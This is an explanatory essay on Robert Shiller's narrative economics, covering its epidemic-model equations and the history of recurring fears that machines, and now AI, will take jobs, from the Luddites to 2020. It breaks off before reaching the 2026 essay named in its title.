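# Robert Shiller's Narrative Economics and the Spread of Fears about Machines and AI

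## What Shiller means by a narrative, and the epidemic equations he borrows

Narrative economics is the study of how popular stories spread and change, and of their role in economic booms and slumps. Robert Shiller, the Yale economist who gave the term its current meaning, shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and is best known for his work on speculative bubbles in shares and housing. He presented the idea in January 2017 in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, expanded it into a book in 2019, and applied it to public fear of artificial intelligence in June 2026. Most distinctively, he treats a story as something people catch from each other, and he describes its rise and fall with equations that two Scottish researchers published in 1927 to explain epidemics.

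Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, the printed version of the address, uses "narrative" for a "simple story or easily expressed explanation of events" that people like to bring up in conversation, in the news or on social media, because it stirs other people's emotions or seems to serve the teller's interest. It can be a joke, a heroic tale or just a belief, such as one he finds in the United States in 1920 that prices would eventually fall back to their level before the First World War. The story may be unchecked and have obvious holes. Its wording changes between tellings, but a contagious core survives. The definition is loose, and later researchers have not agreed on a tighter one. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) describes the definition as still fragmented, and its own method looks for claims that one event caused another, which a computer can at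 least search for.

Shiller describes a recession as a time when many people decide to make do with their old furniture, or put off starting a business or hiring. Standard models explain how such caution feeds on itself, since people who spend less reduce other people's income. He thinks this feedback cannot explain why a recession started, and suggests that a new story may have started it. Each story begins in the mind of one person or a few, so it depends partly on chance and is not fully determined by economic conditions, which is why he calls new narratives "causative innovations". He draws on the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that what depends on a few people owes much to chance, while what arises from a great many often has known causes.

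Hume's distinction supports only part of Shiller's argument, though. One person can invent a story, but it affects the economy only when many people repeat it, and they may repeat a gloomy one because business is already bad. Economists call this reverse causality. Shiller grants that he knows of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that it is hard to rule out that the influence runs entirely the other way. The experiments he does cite, from marketing, journalism, education, health and charity, show only that individuals respond to stories. *Narratives in economics* (2021), a review of the field, reports a study of daily surveys of US investors during the covid pandemic, which found that stories and the economy influenced each other. The argument supports calling narratives "partly independent" of the economy, but not much more.

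### From disease to story

William Kermack, a biochemist, and Anderson McKendrick, a physician, devised what epidemiologists now call the SIR model. Avery, Bossert and colleagues write that much of modern epidemiology is still based on it. The model sorts a fixed population of N people into three groups, and Shiller applies each group to the spread of stories.

| Symbol | In a disease | In a story |
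|---|---|---|
| S | susceptible: has not had the disease | has not caught the story |
| I | infective: ill and passing it on | believes the story and is telling it |
| R | recovered: immune, no longer infectious | has stopped telling it |
| c | contagion rate | how readily a meeting turns a listener into a new teller |
| r | recovery rate | forgetting rate: how fast tellers stop |

One equation describes each group's change per unit of time:

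dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The product SI counts the possible pairings of a teller with someone who has not caught the story. In each unit of time, cSI people leave the susceptible group and start telling the story, while rI tellers stop. Listeners count as infected once they find the story convincing enough to pass on, which may take many hearings. Shiller's idea of forgetting includes fading memory, but it is broader. As conversation moves to other subjects, people meet fewer cues that remind them of the story, and it can come to seem irrelevant or at odds with current opinion. The model assumes that everybody mixes with everybody and that c and r stay constant.

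His worked example has N = 100, one initial teller, c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. The equation for tellers can be written as dI/dt = I(cS − r), so their number grows as long as S is larger than r/c, which here is 10. At the outset S is 99, and a single teller recruits about one person every two units of time and stays active for 20 units on average, so the story spreads quickly. The number of tellers peaks at about 67, when only 10 people have not caught the story, and then falls because there are too few new listeners left. This happens even though nobody has refuted the story and it is no less interesting than before. The story eventually reaches almost everyone.

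If c falls to a tenth of its earlier value, to 0.0005, and nothing else changes, the threshold r/c rises to 100. That is more than the 99 listeners available, so the number of tellers shrinks from the start. The story still reaches about 14 people, including the original teller, before it dies out. With c at 0.001, twice as high, it would reach about 80. Near the threshold, a slightly better punch line can be enough to spread a story to most people instead of a few.

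Shiller calls the number of people who have caught the story by the time it dies out the size of the epidemic, R∞. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R gives dS/dR = −(c/r)S, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows. At the end no tellers remain, and the result is

c/r = (1/R∞) × ln[(N − I₀)/(N − R∞)]

where I₀ is the number of initial tellers. The two rates appear only as a ratio, so c/r alone fixes how far a story gets in a given population. Shiller counts a story as viral if it reaches more than half the population, which in this example requires c/r above about 0.014. (In the book he works with fractions of the population instead of head counts, and the same threshold becomes 1.386.)

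If c and r are both multiplied by ten, the story spreads ten times as fast but reaches the same number of people. If the unit is a day, the example peaks after a little more than two weeks. If both rates were a hundred times smaller, it would peak after about four years. One of the seven propositions in *Narrative Economics* (Shiller 2020, the paperback of the 2019 book) is that epidemics of stories can be fast or slow, big or small. Shiller applies this to the fame of economists, noting that mentions of Adam Smith in books did not peak until the 1880s, nearly a century after Smith's death. Because the framework allows a story to run for days or for decades, and to reach 5 percent of people or 95, it rules out very little until somebody measures c and r.

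### Why a story might return

Under the SIR equations, a story rises and falls only once. Epidemiologists have a variant called SIRS, in which recovered people gradually become susceptible again. It adds a term sR to the equation for S and subtracts the same term from the equation for R, where s is the rate at which people who had dropped the story become open to it again. The number of tellers stops changing when S equals r/c, and the number of people who have dropped the story stops changing when rI equals sR. With Shiller's values for c and r, and s set at 0.01, the population settles at 10 people open to the story, 15 telling it and 75 who have dropped it. The number of tellers may overshoot and dip on the way there, but with constant rates the swings die out. SIRS can therefore account for a story that never quite disappears, but not, on its own, for one that goes quiet for 30 years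 and then fills the newspapers again.

A mutation, meaning a change in the story that makes it catch on again, can supply this. Shiller compares it to a new strain of an old, nearly extinct disease, which can start with one person and may spread for a long time before the public notices. In the equations, a mutation raises c or makes people who were immune to the old version susceptible again. He regards these changes as random, so the model can describe what happens after a mutation but can't predict when one will occur.

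One story can also help another spread. Shiller uses the word constellation for a group of related stories that strengthen one another, each sounding plausible because people already know the others. He compares this to a co-epidemic, such as HIV and tuberculosis, which occur together far more often than two independent epidemics would. Researchers have modeled this by making people who have one disease more likely to catch and spread the other. For stories, the contagion rate of one would depend on how many people are telling the other, and a new story could revive a dormant one by bringing it to mind. In his lecture slides *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2019) suggests that such models may matter more in economics than in medicine. His example is the United States in the mid-1890s, when talk of bimetallism (backing money with silver as well as gold), the politician William Jennings Bryan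 and labor unrest spread together. In the book, he proposes that a constellation has more impact than any single story in it. He distinguishes this from a confluence, in which stories that nobody connects happen to push the economy in the same direction at the same time.

Things other than stories can also remind people of a narrative. Shiller proposes that contagion builds on opportunities for repetition, and his example is "Happy Birthday to You", which spread around the world because birthdays keep coming, though few people would name it as their favorite song. Stock price indexes probably helped spread talk about the market in a similar way in the 1920s and 1930s, by giving newspapers a fresh number to write about. Repetition is also relevant to fears about machines, which have come back repeatedly since the early nineteenth century, often attached to a new invention.

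Shiller cites two further amendments that complicate the link between c/r and a story's reach. In the mid-1960s Daryl Daley and David Kendall proposed that tellers stop when they meet someone who already knows the story, because it then seems stale. In the simplest version, meeting such a person is as likely to make a teller stop as meeting a newcomer is to produce a new teller. About a fifth of the population then never hears the story, however contagious it is, and a higher c only makes it spread faster. In 1982 D. J. Bartholomew argued that ceasing to spread an idea is different from forgetting it. A household that stopped talking about the last crash long ago may still be saving because of it. Counts of newspaper mentions can at best track the people telling a story, but its effect on behavior may depend on everyone who ever picked it up.

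### The Laffer curve

The example Shiller measures in the address is the Laffer curve, a diagram of how tax revenue varies with the tax rate. The government collects nothing at a rate of zero, and nothing at 100 percent because nobody would bother to earn. Revenue must therefore rise and then fall in between, so cutting a rate that is already past the peak would bring in more money. The underlying idea was old. Adam Smith had written that taxes can discourage industry, and Andrew Mellon, US Treasury Secretary from 1921 to 1932, had used a similar argument to win tax cuts, after which the public lost interest in it.

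The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew the curve in 1974, but it attracted little attention until 1978. That year Jude Wanniski, an editorial writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, published an article describing Laffer sketching it on a napkin over a steak dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld in a Washington restaurant. Laffer later said he could not remember the event. Shiller tracks the phrase "Laffer curve" by the share of newspaper articles that contain it each year. The share rises strongly from 1977 to 1978, keeps climbing to a peak in 1981, and then declines for many years, with some upturn after 2000. In books, the phrase's use rises until 1983 and declines more slowly.

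This example supports the idea that packaging matters, because the economics of the curve had been available for years before the napkin story popularized it in 1978. It also illustrates Shiller's proposition that truth is not enough to stop a false narrative. Economists objected that the United States was not on the far side of the curve, but nobody made the objection as punchy as the drawing. To support the general point, Shiller cites a study by Soroush Vosoughi and coauthors of 126,000 rumors on Twitter. He reports that users retweeted false stories at six times the rate of true ones.

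The example is weaker as evidence for the epidemic equations. Newspaper mentions peaked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when the government cut the top tax rate on capital gains from 28 to 20 percent. Reporters had to write about the theory behind the policy whether or not people were repeating it in conversation. Shiller himself ties the Laffer curve's contagion to Reagan's election, which implies that c changed with politics instead of staying constant. He also notes that Rubik's Cube followed a similar path in the same years. Both may have been contagious, but the record of almost any novelty may show a similar rise and fall.

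### What a hump can prove

The best systematic evidence Shiller cites is about internet jokes. Bauckhage (2011), in *Insights into Internet Memes*, collected search data on 150 memes and found that the SIRS model reproduced their general course. He had no separate data on how often people passed a meme on or how soon they tired of it, so he generated 1,000 random settings of the model for each meme and refined them until the curve matched the searches. Because he chose the rates to fit the rise and fall in searches, they can't explain it. The model, which kept these rates constant, also tended to underestimate the early contagious stage when interest came in bursts.

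In a follow-up paper, *Mathematical Models of Fads Explain the Temporal Dynamics of Internet Memes* (2013), Bauckhage, Kersting and Hadiji reported that a log-normal curve, a standard lopsided bell shape, had described the earlier data more accurately than the epidemic models. They then fitted simple fad curves to 214 memes and got even better results. In one of these, the Weibull curve, new attention at any moment is a power of the time elapsed multiplied by the share of total interest not yet used up. It has no term for the number of people currently passing the meme on. People who independently noticed something on television and then got bored with it could produce the same curve. Memes may well spread from person to person, but the shape of the curve is not enough to show whether they do.

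Other tests gave similar results. *Do new words propagate like memes?* tracked 90 influential Chinese coinages from 2008 to 2016 and needed two models to describe a word's life, using the epidemic model only for the later stage. *Thought Viruses and Asset Prices* (2018) applied the SIR model to investment ideas such as dot-com shares and cryptocurrencies, and found the expected rise and fall in both Google searches and prices. But people also search for an asset because its price is soaring. Shiller liked the meme data because nonsense should spread and fade independently of other ideas. Stories about jobs or crashes are not independent in this way, because news that affects them arrives every month.

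The equations also leave out anyone who can reach many people at once. If a broadcaster converts a fixed fraction of the remaining susceptibles in every period, regardless of how many tellers there are, the threshold disappears, and even a dull story eventually reaches everyone. Shiller responds in the address that modern media may simply raise the contagion rate, and he cites marketing research in which word of mouth persuades better than other channels. In the book he adds the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who argued in 1955 that news media start a cultural change and conversation completes it, and he concedes that the model may need modifying for broadcasts. He also asked high-income Americans after the stock market crash of October 19, 1987 when they had heard of it, and 97 percent said the same day, at 1:56 p.m. Eastern time on average. He infers that they learned by word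 of mouth, since that was too late for the morning papers and too early for the evening news, but they could also have heard it on the radio.

Some people who broadcast a story have a stake in it. Shiller acknowledges that politicians and advertisers tune stories to make them spread, and he borrows the term "narrative entrepreneurs" for them. Wanniski seems to be one. Such deliberate tuning fits poorly with the idea that stories mutate at random, and it means a burst of coverage may reflect someone's effort more than public interest.

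People also pass on stories less accurately than a virus copies itself. *Financial markets as a Le Bonian crowd during boom-and-bust episodes* (2025) points out, citing classic research on rumor, that retelling can change a message's content and even its nature. Shiller argues that retellings which lose the interesting part die out, so c refers only to successful transmission of the core. That is reasonable, but it leaves the researcher to decide afterwards what the core was. It is also impossible, so far, to know in advance which stories will have a high c. The Cato Institute's review of the book, also titled *Narrative Economics*, says the short answer to why a narrative goes viral is "we don't know", and Shiller says much the same.

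His broadest reply is that the SIR model is partly a metaphor. He writes that no single model covers social epidemics, only a "tool-bag" of them, and he uses the 1927 equations to represent the whole class. Some of these models replace random mixing with networks, and others include people who weigh the evidence before joining in. Carroll and Wang have since connected this literature to work on economic expectations. But if the model is a metaphor, its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody should look for 0.014 in newspaper archives. The qualitative results are still useful. In most of these models, a small rise in contagion or a small fall in forgetting can set off an epidemic after a delay, so by the time the public notices a story, its causes are well in the past. Anyone looking for what set off a wave of fear should therefore start some years before the newspapers filled up with it.

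## How the fear of machines has returned in new forms since 1811

In two chapters of his 2019 book *Narrative Economics*, Shiller treats two centuries of worry about machines as the history of a single story, in which machines do the work and people have no jobs. The machine, the characters and the words for the problem change from one telling to the next. Some of these mutations may be accidents, but Shiller thinks it more likely that creative people such as politicians and marketers helped create them, because they know that an old story once caught on and want it to do so again.

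The idea of self-acting machines is much older than the alarm about them. Aristotle imagined shuttles that wove by themselves, so that masters would need no slaves. Shiller finds great interest in new technology in eighteenth-century newspapers, but little worry about jobs. He dates the first wave of fear to 1811.

### Ludd, Swing and "labor-saving machinery"

In 1811, protesters in Britain who claimed a mythical man named Ludd as their leader turned against a new power loom that was eliminating weavers' jobs. In 1830, rioters destroyed mechanical threshers in the name of Captain Swing, who was also imaginary. The invented leaders fit Shiller's view that a story spreads better with a person attached. He gives no word counts for either wave, noting only that "Luddite" continued to appear in newspapers. The contagion of stories may not explain much here, since farm workers could see for themselves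 what a threshing machine did.

The fear next acquired a more general name. Nineteenth-century writers complained of labor-saving machinery, devices, inventions and processes, so the worry no longer depended on one particular machine. In the United States it became prominent during the depression of 1873–79, when farmers were buying machines faster and some workers were destroying them. In February 1876, an article in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* calculated that the steam from seven tons of coal could make as much cotton thread in ten hours as 70,000 women working by hand, and warned that consumption could not keep up. The article appeared three months before the Centennial Exhibition opened in Philadelphia, although Shiller presents such fears as a response to the exhibition, which had a 1,400-horsepower steam engine at the center of its machinery hall.

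By 1879 the fear was strong enough for a US senator, George Frisbie Hoar, to set up a committee on how far labor-saving processes had displaced manual work. That year the writer Henry George argued in his best seller *Progress and Poverty* that if inventions removed the need for labor altogether, wages would fall to nothing and landowners would take everything. An editorial in the *Daily American* had already argued that labor-saving processes raise up the laboring classes, though with some hardship on the way. Because the editorial was titled "Labor-Saving Machinery", a count of that phrase would include reassurance as well as fear. Shiller judges from the wider discussion that the reassurance did not persuade people. In an endnote, he adds that an 1879 book on the causes of the depression does not mention labor-saving machines, and he concludes that the narrative did not reach everyone.

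During the depression of the 1890s, the *Los Angeles Times* again partly blamed machinery, pointing out that hatmaking had become nearly nine times as productive but nobody could wear nine times as many hats. People also began to use the phrase "labor-saving machinery" more broadly. A letter to the *Chicago Daily Tribune* in 1897 called department stores labor-saving machines because they needed fewer staff, and in 1899 the mayor of Haverhill, Massachusetts, said the same of trusts, the combinations of companies that fixed prices. Shiller charts how the phrase spread and then faded in books, but by the end of the century people were using it for several different complaints.

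### A robot that took nobody's job

The Czech writer Karel Čapek portrayed machines in human form and called them robots in his play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, which opened in New York in October 1922. The play got strong reviews but was not a big hit at first, and very few newspapers used the word "robot" before the 1930s. Shiller suggests that the word spread slowly because the play had reached few people, and lasted because new inventions kept reminding people of it. In July 1929 the *Los Angeles Times* applied it to an automatic traffic light in Medford, Massachusetts, that had replaced police officers at an intersection. Early in 1931 the same newspaper, using "robots" to mean machines, reported that they were doing the work of 80 million manual workers in the United States, about twice the number of men in the labor force.

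The book treats the play as one of many stories about lost jobs. In a working paper from the same year, *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (2019), Shiller points out that the play contains nothing about robots causing unemployment. The robots rise up and kill nearly all humans, and the horror is a world without love or feeling. Journalists seem to have linked the word "robot" to fears about jobs later. During the Second World War they used it for German "robot bombs", so an increase in the word's use can reflect quite different worries.

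### "Technological unemployment"

The phrase "technological unemployment" is Shiller's best case, because a bad economy alone can't easily explain its timing. It first appeared in 1917, started to spread in 1928 and peaked in books in 1933. In 1928 the United States was prosperous, and the stock market did not crash until October 1929.

Shiller traces the start of this wave of fear to the first official unemployment rate the US government published. In March 1928 Senator Robert Wagner said he believed unemployment was much higher than people recognized, and asked the Department of Labor to study it. Later that month the department reported 1,874,030 unemployed people and 23,348,602 wage earners, which put the unemployed at 7.4 percent of the two groups combined. People had no earlier official rate to compare this with, and it seemed high for a boom, so they looked for a cause.

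In April the *Baltimore Sun* reported that Sumner Slichter, later a prominent labor economist, considered technological unemployment the most serious kind at the time, because labor-saving methods were eliminating jobs faster than new ones appeared. In June the British politician Philip Snowden warned in the *New York Times* that other industrial countries would face the same problem if they followed America. In May 1929 the writer Stuart Chase announced in *Men and Machines* that a "zero hour of accelerating unemployment" was approaching. Share prices rose another 20 percent in the five months after the book came out.

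The story came before the economic collapse, which counts against the idea that the collapse produced it. But the story was not independent of the economy, because the 1.9 million unemployed were real. The phrase also peaked in the worst year of the Depression, when an estimated 25 percent of workers had no job, so the slump probably caused much of the story's spread.

The kind of invention in the news had changed too. Shiller cites the historian Amy Sue Bix, who argues that the famous new products of most of the 1920s, such as the Model T Ford and the radio, did not obviously replace anyone. In the 1930s newspapers wrote about machines that filled cereal boxes, dug ditches and set type by remote control. Some of these inventions were not new. The dial telephone was first patented in 1892, but the switchboard operators it displaced became a popular story only in the Depression. In 1930, three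 weeks after the US Senate got dial telephones, Senator Carter Glass introduced a resolution to remove them, and the Senate passed it. Shiller asks whether invention had sped up or newspapers had become more interested in it because the public was worried, and answers "a little of both".

The frequency of the phrase "technological unemployment" is a less reliable guide to the fear of machines than its neat curve suggests. Shiller told Business Insider that Chase's book popularized the idea, but he notes in his own book that Chase rarely used the phrase, so a count of it would miss most of what Chase wrote on the subject. References to technological unemployment became rarer after 1935, and Shiller thinks this was partly because everyone now understood the concept and writers no longer had to name it. His example is a long *New York Times* article from 1936 on the unemployed, which blamed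 "newly invented machines" without using the phrase. In the epidemic model, a falling curve means that people have stopped telling the story, but in this case many may have gone on telling it in other words.

### "Automation" and the office worker

After World War II, computers gave the fear of machines a new form. "Labor-saving" had suggested a worker with a better tool, but "automation", a word that took off in newspapers around 1955, suggested production with nobody nearby, except perhaps a technician pressing buttons in a distant control room. In 1956 visitors to a refrigerator factory watched 2,613 machines and tools turn out two refrigerators a minute, and reported that no human hand touched the steel. The fear also spread to mental work. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, Katharine Hepburn played a reference librarian whose department is threatened by her company's new computer.

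The most useful evidence for this wave comes from interviews rather than word counts. Samuel Lubell, an analyst of public opinion, interviewed people about the recession in the spring of 1958 and found that relatively few mentioned automation. When he went back in 1959, every third or fourth worker could cite a case of someone displaced by a machine, often from personal experience. By then, the word "automation" had been spreading in newspapers for three or four years. Shiller reads the interviews as evidence of a sudden shift in public opinion. They also suggest that a word can spread in newspapers well before it enters ordinary conversation, and that it may take a recession for conversation to catch up.

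Officials and unions responded slowly. The labor leader George Meany tied his demand for a 35-hour week to automation in 1963, and President Lyndon Johnson signed a bill creating a national commission on the subject in 1964. By the time the commission reported in 1966, the scare was mostly over. The *Wall Street Journal* had already run an article in 1965 headed "Automation Alarm Is Proving False", which noted that a major convention of the United Auto Workers had not mentioned automation. The 1960s are the best-documented case of a fear that really faded, because a union with every reason to talk about automation had dropped the subject and no new phrase had obviously replaced it.

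### From office computers to artificial intelligence

Use of the word "automation" spiked again in the early 1980s, during two recessions that pushed US unemployment into double digits. This time the fear extended to office work. Andrew Pollack wrote in the *New York Times* in 1982 that computers were taking over the work of secretaries and clerks and might do the same to middle managers, and the article included the line "I don't see where we can run to this time". Shiller also finds a large spike in the word "robot" in those years, which he connects with the success of home computers and with films such as the *Star Wars* trilogy and *The Terminator*. These films sold tickets and toys as well as spreading worry about machines. One company that began selling household robots in 1983 predicted that 10 to 20 percent of American households would own one within two years, but the robots were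 practically useless and the product line failed.

Use of the word "automation" spiked for a third time around 1995, with the internet. One article that Shiller quotes argued that tractors had put only farmers out of work, but computer networks could spread into almost every kind of job. The economy boomed this time, and Shiller says the story had turned into one about opportunity. He warns that key words can keep turning up in searches long after they have lost their economic meaning. He guesses that people bought internet shares partly because they felt inadequate beside the new technology, but this is hard to test because rising share prices also gave them a reason to buy.

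Shiller dates the start of the book's latest wave of fear to about 2016, based on Google searches. To explain it, he points to Apple's talking assistant Siri and the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy* (both in 2011), driverless cars, and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Because his theory allows for slow epidemics, the five-year gap between the 2011 events and the wave neither contradicts it nor gives it much support.

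In each wave, writers claimed that past experience no longer applied. Chase wrote of a zero hour in 1929, and in 1932 Charles Whiting Baker wrote that earlier worries had been mistaken but automatic machinery was "only a thing of yesterday". Writers in 1982 and 1995 said much the same about computers. This recurring claim is probably better evidence for a single continuing story than any of the curves.

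Phrase counts are weakest as evidence of fear in the case of "artificial intelligence", where they measure attention rather than alarm. Unlike "technological unemployment", the phrase does not name a harm, and an article containing it may be about a research result, a share price or a new phone. Shiller sent Business Insider a chart of both phrases in newspapers since 1900. He described the recent surge in "artificial intelligence" as "an order of magnitude bigger", but added that it had not scared people much so far. In the last chapter of the book, Shiller also writes that machines did not seem very scary at the time of writing.

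### Worse jobs instead of no jobs

People may fear degrading work more than unemployment. In the paper on job degradation, Shiller argues that they also worry that their next job will be demeaning, or so routine that it means nothing to them. He traces this worry to sources long before modern machinery, including the Book of Ecclesiastes and Martin Luther's teaching that everyone has a calling. In 1785 an American farmer wrote in the *Connecticut Courant* that he had once thought of selling his farm because the work was repetitive, but he also described his pride in straight furrows and in the independence of owning land.

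The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that machinery would sooner or later take over any manufacturing task that consists of doing exactly the same thing repeatedly. He did not think dull work was a great evil unless it made the rest of life dull too, and he believed factory life was stimulating in other ways. In the play *R.U.R.*, the manager of the robot company explains that the best worker is the cheapest, and that the inventor created such a worker by leaving out everything that makes a person more expensive. Herbert Simon argued in 1966 that computers might fully automate the jobs of doctors, company presidents and professors. Shiller thinks this raises the question of where such people would find work with as much purpose.

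Some writers welcomed the prospect of machines replacing workers. Robert Theobald, briefly among the most famous economists of the 1960s, asked what was so good about keeping people on an assembly line. He wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income and thought people would find something more meaningful to do. Edmund Phelps took nearly the opposite view, that for most people even unstimulating work is better than staying at home.

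The evidence for this second fear is weaker than for the first. It is mostly quotations from economists and other authors, with no count of how common the worry was. The farmer of 1785 never mentions labor-saving machinery, and Shiller has to imagine that he would not have welcomed a machine to do his plowing. The distinction still matters, because someone who expects a worse job may never use a phrase like "technological unemployment", and may be right to worry even if jobs are plentiful.

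### What the counts leave out

"Labor-saving machinery" gave way to "technological unemployment", which gave way to "automation". If people only changed their vocabulary, each phrase could rise and fall in use while the fear itself stayed nearly constant. Adding up the counts for all the phrases would help, but someone has to decide whether to include others that were popular for a time, such as "power age", "electronic brain" and "cybernation". The book also measures "labor-saving machinery" and "technological unemployment" as a share of words in books, but "automation" and "artificial intelligence" as a share of newspaper articles, so the heights of the two sets of curves can't be compared.

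Shiller already knew which phrases had become common when he chose which to study, and he knew when the depressions were when he identified the waves of fear. His list of the largest US downturns since 1854 includes those of 1857–59, 1907–14 and 1973–75, but he describes no wave of machine fear for any of them. He does report one useful search that failed. He expected that the cotton gin and other machines would have made slaveholders in the American South worry about the price of slaves, since the machines replaced some of the work slaves were forced to do, but he found very little sign of this worry in newspapers. More searches for fears that should have spread if the theory is right would make it easier to judge the cases that fit it.

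Shiller's evidence for 2007–9 varies with the words he tracks. In chapter 14, he writes that automation stories trailed off in the 2000s, partly because the financial crisis distracted people from them. In chapter 19, he reports that the number of articles containing both "robot" and "jobs" almost tripled between the second half of 2007 and the first half of 2009. Searching for both words comes closer to measuring the fear of machines, but newspapers write more about jobs in any recession, and an article can contain both words without connecting them.

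Shiller acknowledges much of this. He calls his histories of recurring narratives "works in progress" and says that the meanings of words shift over time, so researchers have to read the texts and not just count them. Search engine companies do not disclose how they estimate the number of hits, and putting a phrase in quotation marks sometimes produces more Google results, even though it should narrow the search. He would like economists to run regular interviews and focus groups for decades, and to build searchable collections of sermons, letters and diaries.

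He also argues that people may rarely mention a story that is important. In 1932 the journalist Arthur Krock traveled 10,000 miles across the United States writing down conversations. People talked incessantly about the hardships of the Depression but hardly mentioned economic theories, even though "technological unemployment" was close to its peak in print. Shiller's conclusion is reasonable, but it makes his account harder to refute, because he treats frequent mentions as evidence that a story mattered but does not treat infrequent mentions as evidence against its importance.

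### Whether the fears were wrong

Many of the people who feared machines in these waves were right about their own trades. Shiller makes the waves look more like false alarms when he says that people mistake the hardships of a temporary slump for the effects of machines. About half of US workers were in agriculture during the depression of the 1870s, and fewer than 2 percent are today. Most of those who left farming eventually found different work, which shows that economies have created new jobs in the past but doesn't prove that they always will.

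In the paper, Shiller cites David Ricardo, a leading economist of the early nineteenth century, who added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821. Ricardo wrote it to correct his earlier belief that whatever raised a society's net income, which goes to landlords and capitalists, would also raise its gross income. He now saw that the fund that pays landlords and capitalists could grow while the fund that supports workers shrank. For example, if a new machine made horses more useful, a farmer might replace hired men with horses and spend the men's wages on feed.

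Marshall and, more recently, the labor economist David Autor have explained that this has not generally happened because machines take over some tasks but make the remaining ones more valuable or create new ones. Shiller accepts that as a description of the past, but says it is "not a theorem in basic economics", and that the fortunes of manual labor could still collapse. He pairs Ricardo's example with a later one from the economist Wassily Leontief, in which the horses are replaced. Their numbers fell drastically once engines could do most of their work.

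## How fear of job loss could cause job loss, from the 1930s to AI in 2026

Shiller thinks that the fear of machines can destroy jobs even when the machines do not. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term that the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined in 1948. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A story spreads that machines are about to replace workers.
2. People who believe it expect to earn less, or become less sure of what they will earn.
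3. They put off purchases that can wait, such as a house or a car, and firms put off hiring and investment.
4. Sales fall and firms cut jobs.
5. People blame the machines for the lost jobs, and the story spreads further.

Al Smith, who lost the 1928 US presidential election, described the third step in a 1931 newspaper article that Shiller quotes. He wrote that a man who is unsure of his job will hoard his money. Many people at the time had a simpler theory, in which machines replaced workers, who then had no wages to spend. In Shiller's version, people who still have their jobs may also cut back, so the belief that machines will replace workers could cause job loss even without real machines or layoffs to start it.

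The prophecy comes true only in part, because people lose their jobs when customers stop buying, not when machines replace them, and such jobs can return when spending recovers. The fifth step therefore depends on people mistaking a temporary slump for permanent job losses caused by machines.

### How much feedback the economy supplies by itself

In the standard account of how a fall in spending feeds on itself, a cut of $100 leaves somebody else $100 poorer, and that person then spends less too. The share of each extra dollar of income that people spend is called the marginal propensity to consume, or MPC. If they cut back by the same share when they lose a dollar, the rounds add up to

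1 + MPC + MPC² + … = 1/(1 − MPC)

This sum is the multiplier. With an MPC of 0.8 it would be 5, and a small shock could cause a deep recession. Shiller compares the process to an epidemic in which the MPC takes the place of the contagion rate and nobody recovers. But he also cites survey research on how Americans used tax rebates, which put the MPC at only one-quarter to one-third. That makes the multiplier between 1.33 and 1.5. For output to fall by 3 percent, people would have to cut their spending by 2 percent or more before any feedback began. Something else has to cause that first cut or add to the feedback, and Shiller thinks stories can do both.

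If the MPC is 0.3 and each dollar of lost income also frightens other people into cutting another 30 cents of spending, the multiplier rises from 1.43 to 2.5. The extra 30 cents is illustrative, and Shiller doesn't estimate the real figure.

Fear of machines might have an unusually strong effect on spending. The survey evidence is about one-off rebates, and according to the permanent income hypothesis, people respond little to income changes they expect to be temporary. Someone who thinks a machine has ended their occupation expects a permanent loss and has reason to cut back much more. The same layoff could therefore reduce spending more if workers blame a machine rather than a bad year.

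### The Great Depression with and without machines

Shiller's main historical case is the Great Depression, but in his 2017 address he explained it without mentioning technological unemployment. He discussed the stock market crash of October 1929, sermons that blamed the crash on moral excess, memories of the sharp fall in prices in 1920–21, fear of communism, and alarming news from Europe and Asia. He mentioned fears about technology only in his account of the years before the 2007–9 recession, when Facebook, YouTube and the iPhone were new. In his 2019 book, he added technological unemployment to his explanation of the Depression.

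Shiller may have found more evidence in those two years, and he has always argued that several stories combined to make the Depression so severe. But he does not say how much each one contributed, and some of them could have led people to behave the same way. In 1932 the writer Catherine Hackett compared housewives to stock market investors because the housewives were buying only necessities while they waited for prices to stop falling. A woman might have put off buying a coat for that reason, or because she feared that a machine would take her husband's job.

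The book's best evidence that a story about machines changed what businesses did concerns technocracy, a movement led by the engineer Howard Scott that wanted technicians to run the economy. Scott predicted that 20 million people would be unemployed within two years unless the country adopted his rather vague program. Shiller quotes a 1933 report in the *New York Times* that fear of technocracy had held up business contracts. The Depression was at its worst by then, so technocracy could have deepened or prolonged it but not started it. Shiller infers the wider effect on the economy, writing that the idea "must have resulted in a hesitation to spend, invest, and hire".

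He also describes a trade show of automatic office machines that opened next to Grand Central Station in New York in the week before the crash. Many people from Wall Street would have passed it, but he has no evidence that anybody sold shares because of it.

The fear began to spread in 1928, before the slump, so the slump cannot have created it. That doesn't show that the fear caused the slump, though. The economy kept booming for over a year after the fear took off, so any early effect on spending was too small to end the boom. The timing fits better with the fear making the slump worse than with the fear starting it. Business Insider likewise reports Shiller's view that the attention to technological unemployment was an important factor in worsening the Depression.

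Shiller accepts that slumps produce gloomy stories, but argues that stories also influence slumps, and that a feedback loop needs only some effect in each direction. In the preface to the 2020 paperback, he adds that output in most recessions falls only a few percent below its trend, so the hesitancy that needs explaining is small and its cause is hard to establish. Bigger slumps should be easier to explain, but they are rare. This describes the difficulty fairly but leaves open whether the effect of stories is large or trivial.

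Later episodes don't settle whether fear of job loss causes job loss. Shiller suggests that fear of automation may have caused the recessions of 1957–58 and 1960–61. Few of the people Samuel Lubell interviewed during the first recession mentioned automation, which counts against this explanation, but his interviews from the second fit it better. The scare of 1995 came before a boom.

### From the 2020 warning to the 2026 essay

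In 2020, when US unemployment was near a 50-year low, Shiller told Business Insider that the story of AI displacing workers might catch on if the next recession pushed unemployment up substantially. People would then spend less out of fear for their careers, and the recession would get worse. Covid brought a recession that same year, but it was a poor test of his warning because the pandemic was a more urgent fear than AI. In his preface to the paperback, written a few months into the pandemic, Shiller discusses stories about the disease and about police brutality but does not mention AI.

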